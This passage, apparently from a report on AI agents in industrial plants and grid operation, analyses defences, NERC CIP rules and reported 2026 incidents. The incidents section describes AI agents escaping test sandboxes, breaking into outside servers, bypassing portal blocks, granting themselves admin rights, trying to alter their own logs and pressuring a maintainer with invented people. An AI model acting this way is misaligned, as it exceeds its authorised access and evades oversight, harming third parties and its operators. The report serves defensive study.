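| A controller's own refusal | Rejected a stop command at first | The controller may also reject a legitimate command |
| Passwords | Models got in with factory defaults | Staff must change passwords and keep them available in an emergency |
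| Trusted SCADA connections | One gateway offered access to 14 devices | More gateways mean more servers and more maintenance |

These are single observations and cannot support a ranking. In one run the model did not get round the local-control setting, but another model with more time might have. If the setting is a physical switch, no software on the network can move it, and it can stop an attack without any need to detect it. The key switch on a PLC protects the controller's program in the same way.

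A factory can leave many machines in local control because its staff work beside them, but a pipeline company cannot do this at an unstaffed compressor station 200 kilometres away, where the SCADA system is installed so that operators can start equipment remotely. The company could still keep local control for rare operations, such as loading a new program, and pay to send a technician.

The controller's rejection of a stop command calls for more caution, because it may protect production from an intruder but could also prevent an operator who sees smoke from stopping the equipment immediately. The emergency stop should therefore have its own wiring, independent of the network and of any check on remote commands.

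### Limiting what a SCADA gateway can do

The most useful finding for plant network designers concerns the gateway with 14 connections. Segmentation could not separate the PLCs from the gateway because it had to communicate with all of them. Signed commands would not have helped much either, because an attacker who controls the gateway may be able to use it to sign commands.

Signing would still protect against an intruder who reaches a PLC by another path, as in PLCBench, where 137 of the 142 attempts that could read from a controller also changed something relevant. Requiring a valid signature for changes, but not for data requests, would add a barrier at a step where the agents rarely failed. An operator needs both signing and a limit on the gateway, and old controllers may support neither without a protective device in front of them.

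The operator can limit the gateway by separating permission to read data from permission to send commands. Booz Allen's gateway served two production cells. If each cell had its own command gateway, and a third machine had read-only access to both cells, a break-in at one command gateway would expose only that cell. Control-room staff could still monitor the whole factory, but they would lose some convenience, and the company would have two more servers to patch and back up. The separation fails if all three machines share an administrator password.

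The same split would confine the operator's own AI agent to one cell, so the security team and the automation engineers could share the cost.

### Using the minutes that defences buy

A defence that delays an attacker helps only if someone acts during the delay. If an attack lasts 16 minutes and the first alert comes after two, an analyst who needs ten minutes to decide that the alert is genuine has four left to reach someone with the authority to disconnect the plant. At night, that person may be asleep. Operators could give the control room that authority in advance, or let software isolate the network automatically, which risks a needless shutdown.

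A plant can keep producing with its OT network disconnected from the office network, and SCADA and the PLCs can keep working, if it does not depend on outside services such as a cloud-based optimiser or the office user directory. The operator loses remote support and current business data while the link is down. The operator has to rehearse the disconnection because hidden dependencies tend to appear only when the link is cut.

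Alerts are also harder to get than the 16-minute example suggests. The agents in Booz Allen's tests became harder to notice once they used the equipment's own protocols and connections it already trusted. A monitoring system that flags unusual traffic may miss a normal-looking command to change a motor's speed. The firm therefore recommends watching for changes to controllers and industrial functions. Engineers also make such changes legitimately, so the monitoring team needs an accurate maintenance schedule to tell planned work from an intrusion.

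Operators can use AI to find these gaps before an attacker does. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude to emulate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, in far less time than they would otherwise have needed. Industrial systems react badly to unexpected traffic, and even an unsuccessful attack can halt operations, as Yeniçağ notes. Such tests should be run in a simulation because even a well-meant test on the live network could do the same.

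For attacks that succeed anyway, Booz Allen recommends keeping tested backups of controller logic, settings and operator screens, and practising restoring them. A manufacturer also has to decide what to do with goods it made during the intrusion. Eurasia Review suggests measuring production independently of the control system and agreeing on quarantine procedures with customers beforehand. Separate instruments cost money to buy and calibrate, but without them a company could restart its machines within a day and still be unable to prove that the parts in its warehouse meet specifications.

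## AI agents that acted outside their authorised scope in 2026

The agents in those laboratory tests attacked industrial equipment because researchers had told them to. In 2026, two AI companies and a government institute disclosed that agents had entered or targeted outside systems that nobody had asked them to touch. None of these agents worked in a plant, but their behaviour bears on whether an operator can rely on an agent to follow its instructions when a task becomes difficult.

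### Three incidents during cybersecurity tests

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. OpenAI allowed each agent to attack the software in its own task, inside a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer), and to install software packages from an internal server. The agents had no direct internet access, and agents on separate tasks were not supposed to communicate.

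The agents communicated through an unauthorised channel, reached the internet and searched other companies' systems for answers, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). One of those companies was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's accompanying technical report. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI models, investigated independently. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, puts the number of agents using the channel at about 1,200.

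OpenAI had restricted the network, but the package server had flaws that neither OpenAI nor the server's maker knew about, and many agents shared one credential for it. OpenAI had also not applied the safeguards it uses in its products. It had monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run them on these tests. It now estimates that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

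Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into a total of three real organisations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the models' task was to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompt stated that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the test environment. Nobody had told the models which systems were off limits.

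The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and accessed several hundred rows of a real company's data. It recognised at some point in all four of its runs that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned its way back to the view that everything around it was simulated, then published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model compromised one company's application, concluded that the target was real and stopped. Anthropic sees these differences as a possible sign that newer models behave better, but cautions that three isolated cases are not a controlled comparison.

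In 122 test runs with seven models, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had left network access open, had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and had not told the agents to leave real people alone.

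Anthropic's six runs amount to about one in 23,500. At AISI, Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. Those runs were not independent, because some later agents reused what an earlier one had left behind. Neither rate can be used to estimate how often an agent in a plant would overstep. Anthropic's total covers every run in which a model could have obtained internet access, and the company does not report how many of those had an open connection. The difference between the two rates suggests that an agent's surroundings strongly affect how often it oversteps.

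### The Medicare portal and other ordinary tasks

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicines as part of an internal test of its abilities, not a hacking exercise. The agent could use the portal as any researcher would. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent bypassed the block and opened non-public files.

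Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The portal was an old system whose restrictions were insufficient, and the government has since asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected site. Neither OpenAI nor the government has explained what limits OpenAI had placed on the agent's web access.

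OpenAI's technical report describes similar behaviour in other ordinary work. In May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to online files it could not reach. After searching at length for a solution, it tried to compromise the package server. Another agent had to publish a post showing a particular update time, but the interface offered no way to set one. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine and changed the time. The training process scored this as a success, which made similar behaviour more likely.

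In each case the agent faced a task that it could not finish by permitted means, and the same pattern appears in the cybersecurity tests. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Some of AISI's prompts wrongly implied that the task had no solution within the rules, although agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed.

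Agents in plants will regularly face tasks they cannot finish because a sensor is offline, a manual is missing or an account expired on a Sunday. An operator could test how an agent responds by giving it such a task on a test bench, for example diagnosing a pump whose vibration data it has no right to read. The agent should report that it lacks access. If it starts looking for another account instead, it is unsuitable for a plant, even if it diagnoses the pump correctly.

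### How long detection took

| Incident | First unauthorised action | When the tester noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 8 July | 19 July | 11 days |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | 54 days |
| Anthropic's three breaches | April (earliest) | 24 July | About three months |
| AISI's tests | 25 July | 28 July | About three days |

The first row counts only from the July round of tests, which favours OpenAI. An internal team had noticed an agent using the message board and the internet in late May. On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face, a security alert led responders to the test itself, but the on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it. OpenAI had no rule for acting on the alert. Its responders must now pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

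A plant could adopt a stricter rule with little disruption if conventional control can take over from the agent. It may need a stricter rule because the fastest run in Booz Allen's factory test reached the control zone in about 16 minutes. AISI stopped all its runs within an hour of its alert, but the agents had already been active for three days.

The victims did not reliably detect the breaches either. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face caught and contained the attack by itself, and disclosed it five days before OpenAI named its own models. But the two organisations that Anthropic initially reached had noticed nothing. The Australian government learned of its breach from an email that OpenAI sent to a public mailbox on 10 September, 84 days after the event. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health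 portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation will also examine why its own systems missed the intrusion.

Manifold Security, which sells AI security, has compiled 59 public incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. According to the company's figures in IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days, and only 24% of the incidents came with a full account of the cause. Operators therefore choose models using information that is months old and incomplete.

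On 9 October, Anthropic reported that its agents had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police and submitted a federal form that they had been told not to submit (Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*). A week later, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them critical, and had taken months to discover or disclose them, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In November, OpenAI disclosed another case, in which an agent wrote programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. The company suspects that training the model to resist prompt injection contributed to this.

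None of the incidents described here affected physical equipment or involved an agent deployed by a plant operator. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in November that such losses of control were so far "occurring in cyberspace", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. This offers limited reassurance, because few plants yet let agents send commands, and some plants that use AI do not know whether it can send them.

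### Instructions and enforced permissions

An instruction is text that a model takes into account when choosing its next action. The model may follow it, misread it or give more weight to its goal. An enforced permission is a control in software or hardware outside the model that blocks an action regardless of what the model chooses. If an operator tells a maintenance agent never to change a set point but gives it an account that can, the operator is relying entirely on the model to comply. If the account is read-only, the SCADA host rejects any command to change the set point.

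The federal form is the clearest example from 2026, because the agents were told not to submit it but evidently still could. A less obvious weakness appeared in an episode at Hugging Face, where one agent paused after reasoning that its task did not cover harm to a real company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued. Other agents read the same board and refused to take part. A policy gate that accepts approval only from a named person's account would have rejected the message.

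Anthropic's prompt had a different flaw: it made a false statement about internet access. A plant could easily repeat this error. For example, an engineer might test an agent on a simulated compressor station and tell it that nothing it does is real, when a copied setting has connected it to the live SCADA host. The agent would then have good reason to try extreme pressures. An accurate prompt would help, but a test network with no route to the live plant would prevent the accident even if the prompt was wrong.

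Good instructions are still worth writing. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of which systems were in scope would probably have kept its models off the internet. OpenAI reports that the system prompt and surrounding software of its commercial product can reduce its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. That figure comes from the company's own preliminary experiments and does not separate the effect of the prompt from that of the software. A hundredfold reduction is also not enough when agents handle many tasks. If unguarded agents overstepped in 2% of tasks, the reduction would bring that down to one task in 5,000, and a company whose agents handled 1,000 tasks a day would still have an incident about every five days.

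Enforced permissions can also fail, as OpenAI's network restrictions and the Medicare portal's blocks did when agents got past them. The package server gave agents more reach than OpenAI had intended, and the portal ran on old software. Because a flaw in a permitted system can give an agent more access than the operator intended, the operator should ask what else an agent could do through a work-order system or a historian if that system had an undiscovered flaw. OpenAI concluded that each security objective needs several independent controls. One such control did hold in July, when the agents tried to tamper with the records of their own actions. None of the attempts OpenAI observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors used.

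Stricter enforcement is expensive and makes agents less useful. OpenAI says its new controls required substantial engineering work and delayed its research. According to Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), several US banks have responded to the incidents by restricting their agents' credentials, limiting how long the agents can work and preparing backups in case they have to shut one down. No bank had suffered such an incident, but one source said that the Hugging Face case had discouraged banks from adopting the newest models. A time limit also stops an agent from finishing long diagnostic work, which is one of the better reasons to use an agent in a plant.

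### The near-miss argument and a reply

Leo Simonovich, head of industrial cybersecurity at Siemens Energy, which makes power-station and grid equipment, argues in POWER magazine that infrastructure operators should treat the incidents as near misses. In safety engineering, a near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, and engineers investigate it much as they would an accident. Simonovich says the attacks were side effects of agents pursuing other goals and happened at two separate developers, so a fluke is unlikely. He adds that AI can find and exploit a weakness within 15 minutes, while infrastructure companies take months to discover an incident and recover.

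He wants operators to install patches faster and more often, and to expect a lot of software that its makers no longer support. Where no patch is available, he recommends segmentation, least privilege, lists of approved software and stored copies of known safe configurations. Patching is the most expensive of these measures for a plant, and it will often be better to spend first on segmentation and least privilege, which also restrict the operator's own agents.

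Simonovich writes about agents as an outside threat, and a sceptic can reasonably object to using his argument to doubt a plant's own agent. Most of the serious incidents arose in cybersecurity tests, where the task was to break into something and the testers had switched off the usual safeguards. OpenAI gave some agents far more computing effort than its customers can buy. AISI warns that its test conditions do not reflect how the public uses these models, and Anthropic says its product safeguards would have blocked the behaviour it found. A maintenance agent that reads vibration data and drafts work orders has no reason to attack anything and few tools for doing so.

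Security specialists partly support this view. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Zack Korman, who runs the AI security firm Embroidery, says an agent is unlikely to commit a crime in the background of a short exchange with a user, but that the risk rises dramatically when someone gives it a long and difficult task and leaves it unattended. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler advised companies that the first two disclosures did not establish an industry pattern but that the risk was no longer hypothetical.

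The objection is convincing for an agent actually confined to reading data and drafting work orders. It is less convincing as a general defence of agents, because the Medicare task was ordinary research and the spreadsheet task was office work. Both incidents happened during OpenAI's own training or testing, so they do not show how often a commercial product would do the same, but they do show that an agent can try to get round a restriction without being told to attack.

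The sceptic's case also depends on enforced permissions that limit what the agent's tools can do. If a maintenance agent is safe because it cannot write to the SCADA host, the operator is not relying on it to obey. That reasoning no longer applies once the operator adds a web browser, a wider account or permission to work unattended overnight, so each addition calls for a new assessment. The 2026 incidents are a reason to check that any agent at the first three levels of authority has an account as limited as the operator believes. They are also a reason to assume that an agent that can send commands will sometimes disregard an instruction, and to ensure that something more than an instruction prevents each dangerous command.

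## AI in electricity grid operation

An electricity grid can store very little energy, so power stations must always generate almost exactly as much as customers use. Some of the equipment that maintains this balance acts within a tenth of a second, while some of the decisions involved take months. A person can check an AI agent's commands in a task that takes an hour but not in one that takes a second, so the limits on an agent have to differ by task.

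### Grid control by time scale

Large generators turn in step with the grid's alternating current, which has a frequency of 50 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second) in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. When customers draw more power than the turbines supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls, and the reverse happens when customers draw less.

The fastest task is protection. If a tree touches a power line, a relay detects the abnormal current and opens a circuit breaker, usually within about a tenth of a second. Frequency control acts over the next few seconds. When the frequency falls, turbine controllers called governors admit more steam, water or gas, and batteries discharge. If that is not enough, relays disconnect some customers to protect the rest of the grid (load shedding). Control-centre software then adjusts selected power stations every few seconds until the frequency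 returns to normal.

Dispatch, the choice of which power stations run and at what output, typically repeats every five to 15 minutes. Control-room staff take minutes or hours to plan most switching, which means opening and closing breakers to reroute power or isolate equipment. Engineers schedule maintenance days or months ahead.

| Time available | Task | What does the work | Suitable role for AI |
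|---|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Disconnecting a fault | Relays and breakers | Checking relay settings beforehand |
| Seconds | Stopping a fall in frequency | Governors, batteries, load shedding | Forecasting how much reserve the grid needs |
| Seconds to minutes | Restoring normal frequency | Control-centre software | Adjusting output within fixed limits |
| Minutes | Dispatch | Optimisation software and operators | Forecasts and recommendations |
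| Minutes to days | Switching and planned outages | Control-room staff and engineers | Drafting and checking plans |
| Days to years | Maintenance and planning | Engineers | Predicting failures |

### Current uses and measured benefits

Grid operators use AI mostly for slower tasks. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of most of the Texas grid, describes machine learning that improves forecasts and gives control-room staff recommendations in real time. Utility Dive reports that utilities already use AI to forecast demand and weather, manage trees near power lines, and coordinate small batteries and other customer equipment.

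A forecasting model needs no permission to issue commands, but a better forecast still saves money because operators keep spare generation ready in case the forecast is wrong. On a grid with 50,000 MW of demand, reducing the typical error from 3% to 2.5% would cut it by 250 MW.

One of the few published measurements is the time taken to process outages. Before a power station or line goes out of service, the grid operator has to check that the remaining network can carry the load even if something else fails. According to OATI, a company that sells software to grid operators, the California Independent System Operator now processes outages in 15 minutes or less, down from six hours. This supplier's figure measures only speed, so it doesn't show whether the faster process finds as many conflicts between outages. The operator could test that by running old requests through both processes and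 comparing the results.

AI can also help set line ratings, the limits on how much power each line may carry. The limit usually depends on heat, because a hot conductor expands and sags towards the ground. A fixed rating has to be low enough for hot, still weather, but a model that forecasts wind and temperature along the route can allow a higher rating on a cool, windy evening. If this adds 150 MW to a line's limit for six hours, and the extra power costs $30 less per megawatt-hour than power from elsewhere, the saving would be $27,000.

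An AI model that calculates power line ratings (the most power each line can safely carry) can affect the grid even if its account is read-only. If the dispatch software accepts new ratings automatically, a rating that is 400 MW too high can lead it to overload the line without the model sending a command to any equipment. Conventional software should therefore cap each rating using a standard heat calculation and measurements from the line.

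Switching advice is useful because the number of possible arrangements grows quickly with the number of switches. Twenty switches that can each be open or closed give more than a million combinations, too many for a dispatcher to consider. An AI model can propose a handful, a conventional simulation can reject those that would overload a line, and the dispatcher can choose from the rest. The dispatcher must also know where crews are working, since closing the wrong breaker could energise a line they are repairing. The crews' own locks and earthing cables protect them even if the agent and the dispatcher both make a mistake.

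OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, which covers work at California's grid operator and two research organisations, presents agents as a way to condense information for human operators, not to replace them. In a March briefing, Texas RE (2026), a regional body that monitors compliance with grid standards, likewise described AI as support for human decisions. These uses correspond to the first three levels of authority, at which an agent reads, advises or drafts.

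### How quickly frequency falls

Human approval is impossible when a large power station suddenly disconnects. The remaining generators briefly cover the shortfall with the energy stored in their rotation, and they slow down as they use it. The inertia constant *H* is the number of seconds for which this energy could supply the generators' full rated output, so generators with a combined rating of *S* store *H·S* of energy.

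Rotational energy depends on the square of speed, so a 1% fall in speed releases about 2% of the energy. This is where the 2 in the formula for the initial fall in frequency comes from:

df/dt = f0·ΔP/(2·H·S)

Here *f0* is the normal frequency and *ΔP* is the lost power. On a 50 Hz grid with *H* = 4 seconds, losing 5% of system capacity makes the frequency fall at 50 × 0.05/(2 × 4), or about 0.31 Hz a second. If nothing responds, the frequency reaches 49 Hz in 3.2 seconds, the level at which automatic load shedding starts in continental Europe.

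A grid with half as much inertia would reach the same point in 1.6 seconds. Wind farms, solar farms and batteries connect through power electronics and do not add inertia as a heavy turbine does, though engineers can program many of them to respond very quickly. On a real grid, governors and batteries start to slow the fall during those first seconds, so the formula gives the time before their help becomes essential and does not forecast a blackout.

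A human operator who needs 30 seconds to read an approval request is too slow for this response. At the initial rate, the frequency would have fallen by more than 9 Hz in that time, and the grid would have collapsed long before then. A language model that takes five seconds to compose a command is also too slow. A small model inside a controller could be fast enough, but it would have to outperform a governor that already does this with a simple formula.

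Sudden drops in consumption cause problems for grid operators. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026) reports that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards, has observed large customers cutting their demand within seconds. NERC has also observed rapid swings in demand, which leave operators little or no time to respond.

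### Fixed limits and decisions that can wait

Protection relays, governors and load shedding need fixed rules that engineers have tested. AI can help choose the settings, for example by simulating thousands of faults to find relays that would trip too early. An engineer can take a week to review a proposed setting, even though the relay will act on it in milliseconds. Since a bad setting may go unnoticed until the next fault, reviewing it deserves as much care as approving a live command.

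Restoring the frequency over the following minutes is slow enough for an agent to act within fixed limits. The same formula can help set those limits. Suppose engineers want no mistake by the agent to make the frequency fall faster than 0.05 Hz a second. With *H* = 4, the agent could suddenly withdraw at most 0.8% of system capacity, or 400 MW on a 50,000 MW grid. This limit has to apply to the combined total of everything the agent controls, because ten batteries with separate limits of 400 MW could withdraw 4,000 MW together.

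The grid's reserves also limit how much capacity an agent can safely control. If the operator holds just enough reserve to cover the loss of a 1,500 MW power station, and an agent withdraws 400 MW at the same moment, the total loss is 1,900 MW, which exceeds the reserve by 400 MW. The operator can buy more reserve or let the agent control less capacity, but either choice reduces the benefit of using the agent.

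Dispatch needs both fixed limits and human supervision. An operator that sends new instructions to 200 power stations every five minutes issues 2,400 an hour, far too many for one person to examine. Conventional optimisation software can keep sending the routine instructions, using the AI's forecasts, while staff review unusual changes.

Planned switching, outage scheduling and maintenance can wait for human approval, as can the response to some emergencies. When one line fails and overloads its neighbours, they may take many minutes to overheat, which gives a dispatcher time to approve a remedy. An agent can save some of that time by preparing plans each morning for the most likely failures. Engineers would check the plans in advance, so the dispatcher would only have to confirm that the chosen plan still suits the state of the grid.

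### What the NERC CIP standards require

NERC's cybersecurity rules, the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, are mandatory for owners and operators of the bulk electric system, which consists mainly of high-voltage lines and larger power stations. The standards mostly exclude the local networks that deliver power to homes. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves and enforces them.

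The main test in NERC's definition is whether the loss or misuse of a programmable device would harm the bulk system within 15 minutes. A system running an agent that can open a transmission breaker clearly meets this test, but one running an agent that drafts next month's maintenance schedule normally does not.

The operator then rates the system low, medium or high impact. It must reassess this rating regularly (ReliabilityFirst, *Tech Talk with RF January 2026*, 2026). The control centres of major grid operators are high impact, while a power station usually needs at least 1,500 MW of capacity to be medium impact. For medium- and high-impact systems, the operator must control physical and electronic access, vet and train staff, install security patches, monitor for intrusions, manage changes and keep recovery plans. It must also report cyber incidents to the industry's information-sharing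 centre and to CISA.

These duties are hard to meet with a model that changes often. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026), a law-firm commentary, singles out the rules on access, changes and vulnerability assessments as ones that frequent updates and light human oversight could make hard to meet. If a vendor replaces its model every six weeks, the operator has to test and document about nine changes a year. The operator can insist on keeping one version, but then it gives up improvements and may have to wait for security fixes.

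Like NIS2, the CIP standards do not cover the quality of an agent's decisions. NERC's separate operating standards cover the state of the grid. According to Mondaq, it is unclear whether a company would face the same enforcement for a violation caused by an AI system's decision as for one caused by a human's. A company would be unwise to count on lighter treatment, since it chose to give the agent its permissions.

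### A cloud-hosted agent under the standards

If an agent in a vendor's cloud only receives sensitive grid information, the information protection rules apply. Mejia's *Grid Transformation* names two requirements for such data, one in CIP-011-3 and one in CIP-004-6. In practice, the operator has to protect the information in transit and in use, authorise each person who can read it, and withdraw access that is no longer needed. This is manageable for a read-only agent, though the vendor's administrators may count as people with access.

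A cloud-hosted agent that can send commands is much harder to fit into the CIP rules. If misuse of the agent could harm the grid within 15 minutes, the computers that run it may need CIP protection. The operator would then have to demonstrate controls over the cloud company's buildings, staff and shared machines. The older standards assumed an operator kept its hardware and software on its own site.

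FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), an order of 19 March, approved 11 CIP standards modified for virtualization, which lets one physical computer run several separate virtual machines. The order set 26 May as the effective date. The changes make it easier to apply the rules to software that moves between machines, but they do not give cloud agents general permission to control the grid.

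FERC was concerned about the phrase "per system capability", which would let an operator exempt itself from some requirements that its system cannot meet. It wants oversight of these exemptions and other protections in place of the unmet requirements. Without such conditions, an operator might install an AI product that it claims cannot produce a required record. It would be better to keep such a product away from live controls.

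A grid operator can avoid much of the difficulty by keeping the agent in the cloud and the authority to act on site. The agent submits a recommendation, and the dispatcher or a local policy gate decides whether to send it through the protected control system. The operator still has to pay to build and maintain the gate. If the gate approves every recommendation automatically, misuse of the agent would affect the grid as quickly as if the agent had direct control.

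In a January roadmap for the CIP standards, NERC (2026) found that most of the OT behind generation, transmission and balancing now lies outside medium- and high-impact coverage. Suppose a company's cloud agent controls 200 batteries of 20 MW each. Every battery is too small to rate above low impact, but together they supply 4,000 MW, or 5% of capacity on an 80,000 MW grid. The rules may still cover the company's control centre, depending on how they define that term. In March, FERC approved a revised definition and new baseline protections against coordinated attacks on low-impact systems (FERC, *Item E-2, Docket No. RM24-8-000*, 2026).

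The proposed protections for low-impact sites included detecting malicious communications, according to the trade magazine POWER. NERC's plan gave companies 36 months after approval to comply, so full compliance would not come until 2029. The delay gives small companies time to buy equipment and train staff, but AI vendors can connect many more batteries in that time.

### NERC and FERC on AI in real-time operation

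As of early December 2026, neither NERC nor FERC appears to have issued a rule specifically on AI that operates the grid in real time. The CIP standards apply to an agent because of what it can affect, whether or not it uses AI. NERC and FERC's recent work on AI mainly concerns data centres as customers. In a July order on large computing loads, FERC (2026) cited NERC's description of load growth as "unprecedented in recent memory". *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM, a large grid operator in the eastern United States, sent FERC separate proposals on such loads in November.

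NERC has taken a more exploratory approach to AI in the control room. In August it joined SAFERai.power, a project to assess AI for utilities led by EPRI, the power industry's research institute (EPRI, 2026). The project will define levels of autonomy, failure modes and guardrails, and publish a free tool for assessing each proposed use. NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, said that understanding possible applications would help the industry see the benefits and reduce the risks. The other founding members include PJM, Microsoft and Nvidia (T&D World, *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*).

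Assessing AI by tier suits the grid better than applying a single rule, because the time scales differ so much. But the framework is voluntary, and some of the companies that will help write it sell AI or want to use it. Grid operators would have stronger evidence if they published the results of their own trials, including how often staff rejected an agent's recommendation and whether they were right to.

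Mondaq found that, as of August, no state utility commission had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations, and only Arizona's had opened an inquiry. New York regulators have since audited utilities' use of AI and warned of a "growing dependency", Utility Dive reports.

### The attacks on Polish and British power plants

Attackers have reached the kind of small site that the strictest North American rules would not cover. On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, they damaged equipment at 30 or more wind and solar farms in Poland. They also attacked a manufacturing company and a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. CERT Polska, Poland's national cyber response team, says in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* that the farms lost contact with the regional network operators, which could no longer control them remotely. The farms kept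 generating, and the grid remained stable.

The attackers had enough access to risk interrupting generation, but even the loss of all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time, according to CERT Polska. This is little evidence of how the grid would cope with an attack on hundreds of sites, or with one on a day with less reserve.

At the large heating plant, security software on the computers blocked the destructive program. At the farms, some operator screens escaped damage because their passwords differed from the default. However, remote access did not require a second proof of identity, many devices still had factory passwords, and the controllers that could check the origin of new software all had that check switched off.

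Most of these weaknesses are easy to correct at one site, but a company with 30 unstaffed substations has to visit or safely reconfigure all of them, give each its own passwords, and make sure that engineers can still get in during an emergency. For instance, a second proof of identity that depends on the mobile network needs a backup in case a storm takes the network down.

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes a more damaging attack the same month on a second, smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. The attack stopped a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system. Staff responded quickly, so the outage was short and customers kept their heating. The private mobile-data network that linked the plant's equipment had let any connected device communicate with any other, an arrangement CERT Polska found to be common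 in Poland.

CERT Polska attributed the December attacks to a group linked to Russia's security service, the FSB. The Hacker News (2026) notes that the security companies ESET and Dragos had attributed them, with moderate confidence, to a different group.

It is unclear whether AI played any part in the attack in Poland. Some of the damage at the substations appears to have been automated, but an ordinary script can work through a list of devices, so the automation is not evidence of an AI agent. The attackers may still have used a language model to write some of their software.

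In July 2026 a cyberattack stopped a small gas-fired power plant in Britain for four days, with no noticeable effect on the national supply. Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) reports that the energy minister, Michael Shanks, confirmed an incident at a "small-scale energy generator" without naming it. The suspicion of an Iranian link comes from press reports, and officials have not published how the attack happened. Woollacott (2026), in *Iranian cyber attack on UK power plant ‘should concern every organization’*, describes the attack as the first of its kind believed to have occurred in the UK.

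Nobody has publicly attributed the British outage to AI, according to Help Net Security. A government source told The Telegraph, as quoted in Business Today's *Landmark hit*, that the plant was far below the size at which a generator must legally report cyber activity. This threshold spares small companies paperwork but makes it harder for the authorities to notice if someone is testing the same attack at several small plants. Requiring a short notice from every generator would be a small burden and might reveal the pattern.

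### Advice-only rules and the cost of a blackout

An advice-only rule lets an AI agent recommend actions but never send commands. The rule can cost little compared with a blackout. For example, if an agent finds dispatch options that would save $25 million a year, and waiting for a person to act loses 10% of those savings, the rule costs $2.5 million a year plus staff time. A blackout that cuts off 10,000 MW for eight hours would cost customers $800 million, assuming each undelivered megawatt-hour costs them $10,000.

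On these invented but plausible figures, letting the agent act freely is worthwhile only if it causes less than one additional blackout every 320 years. To show this with 95% confidence, the operator would need about 960 blackout-free years of realistic testing. Simulation can produce those years quickly, but it may miss rare failures that engineers didn't think to include. The standard would be stricter for a larger blackout, such as the one that hit the north-eastern United States and Ontario in August 2003, which cost the US economy an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion.

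If conventional software keeps an agent from withdrawing more than 400 MW, and the grid holds enough reserve to cover that loss, the agent's mistake alone should not cause a blackout. Requiring approval for every battery adjustment would then prevent little harm and sacrifice most of the benefit, since the opportunity may last only seconds. Requiring approval for outage scheduling has almost no drawback, because a person can review the result within the hour and most of the time saving that the California operator reported would remain.

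Delay can also contribute to a blackout. In 2003, control-room staff at an Ohio utility did not know for more than an hour that their alarm software had failed, and they missed signs that their lines were failing. An agent with read-only access to a separate set of measurements, and no permission to open breakers, might have noticed the discrepancy and alerted them. But staff who relied on such an agent could be just as unprepared if it failed silently, so the control room would need an independent alarm for agent failures.

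## AI in railway signalling and air traffic management

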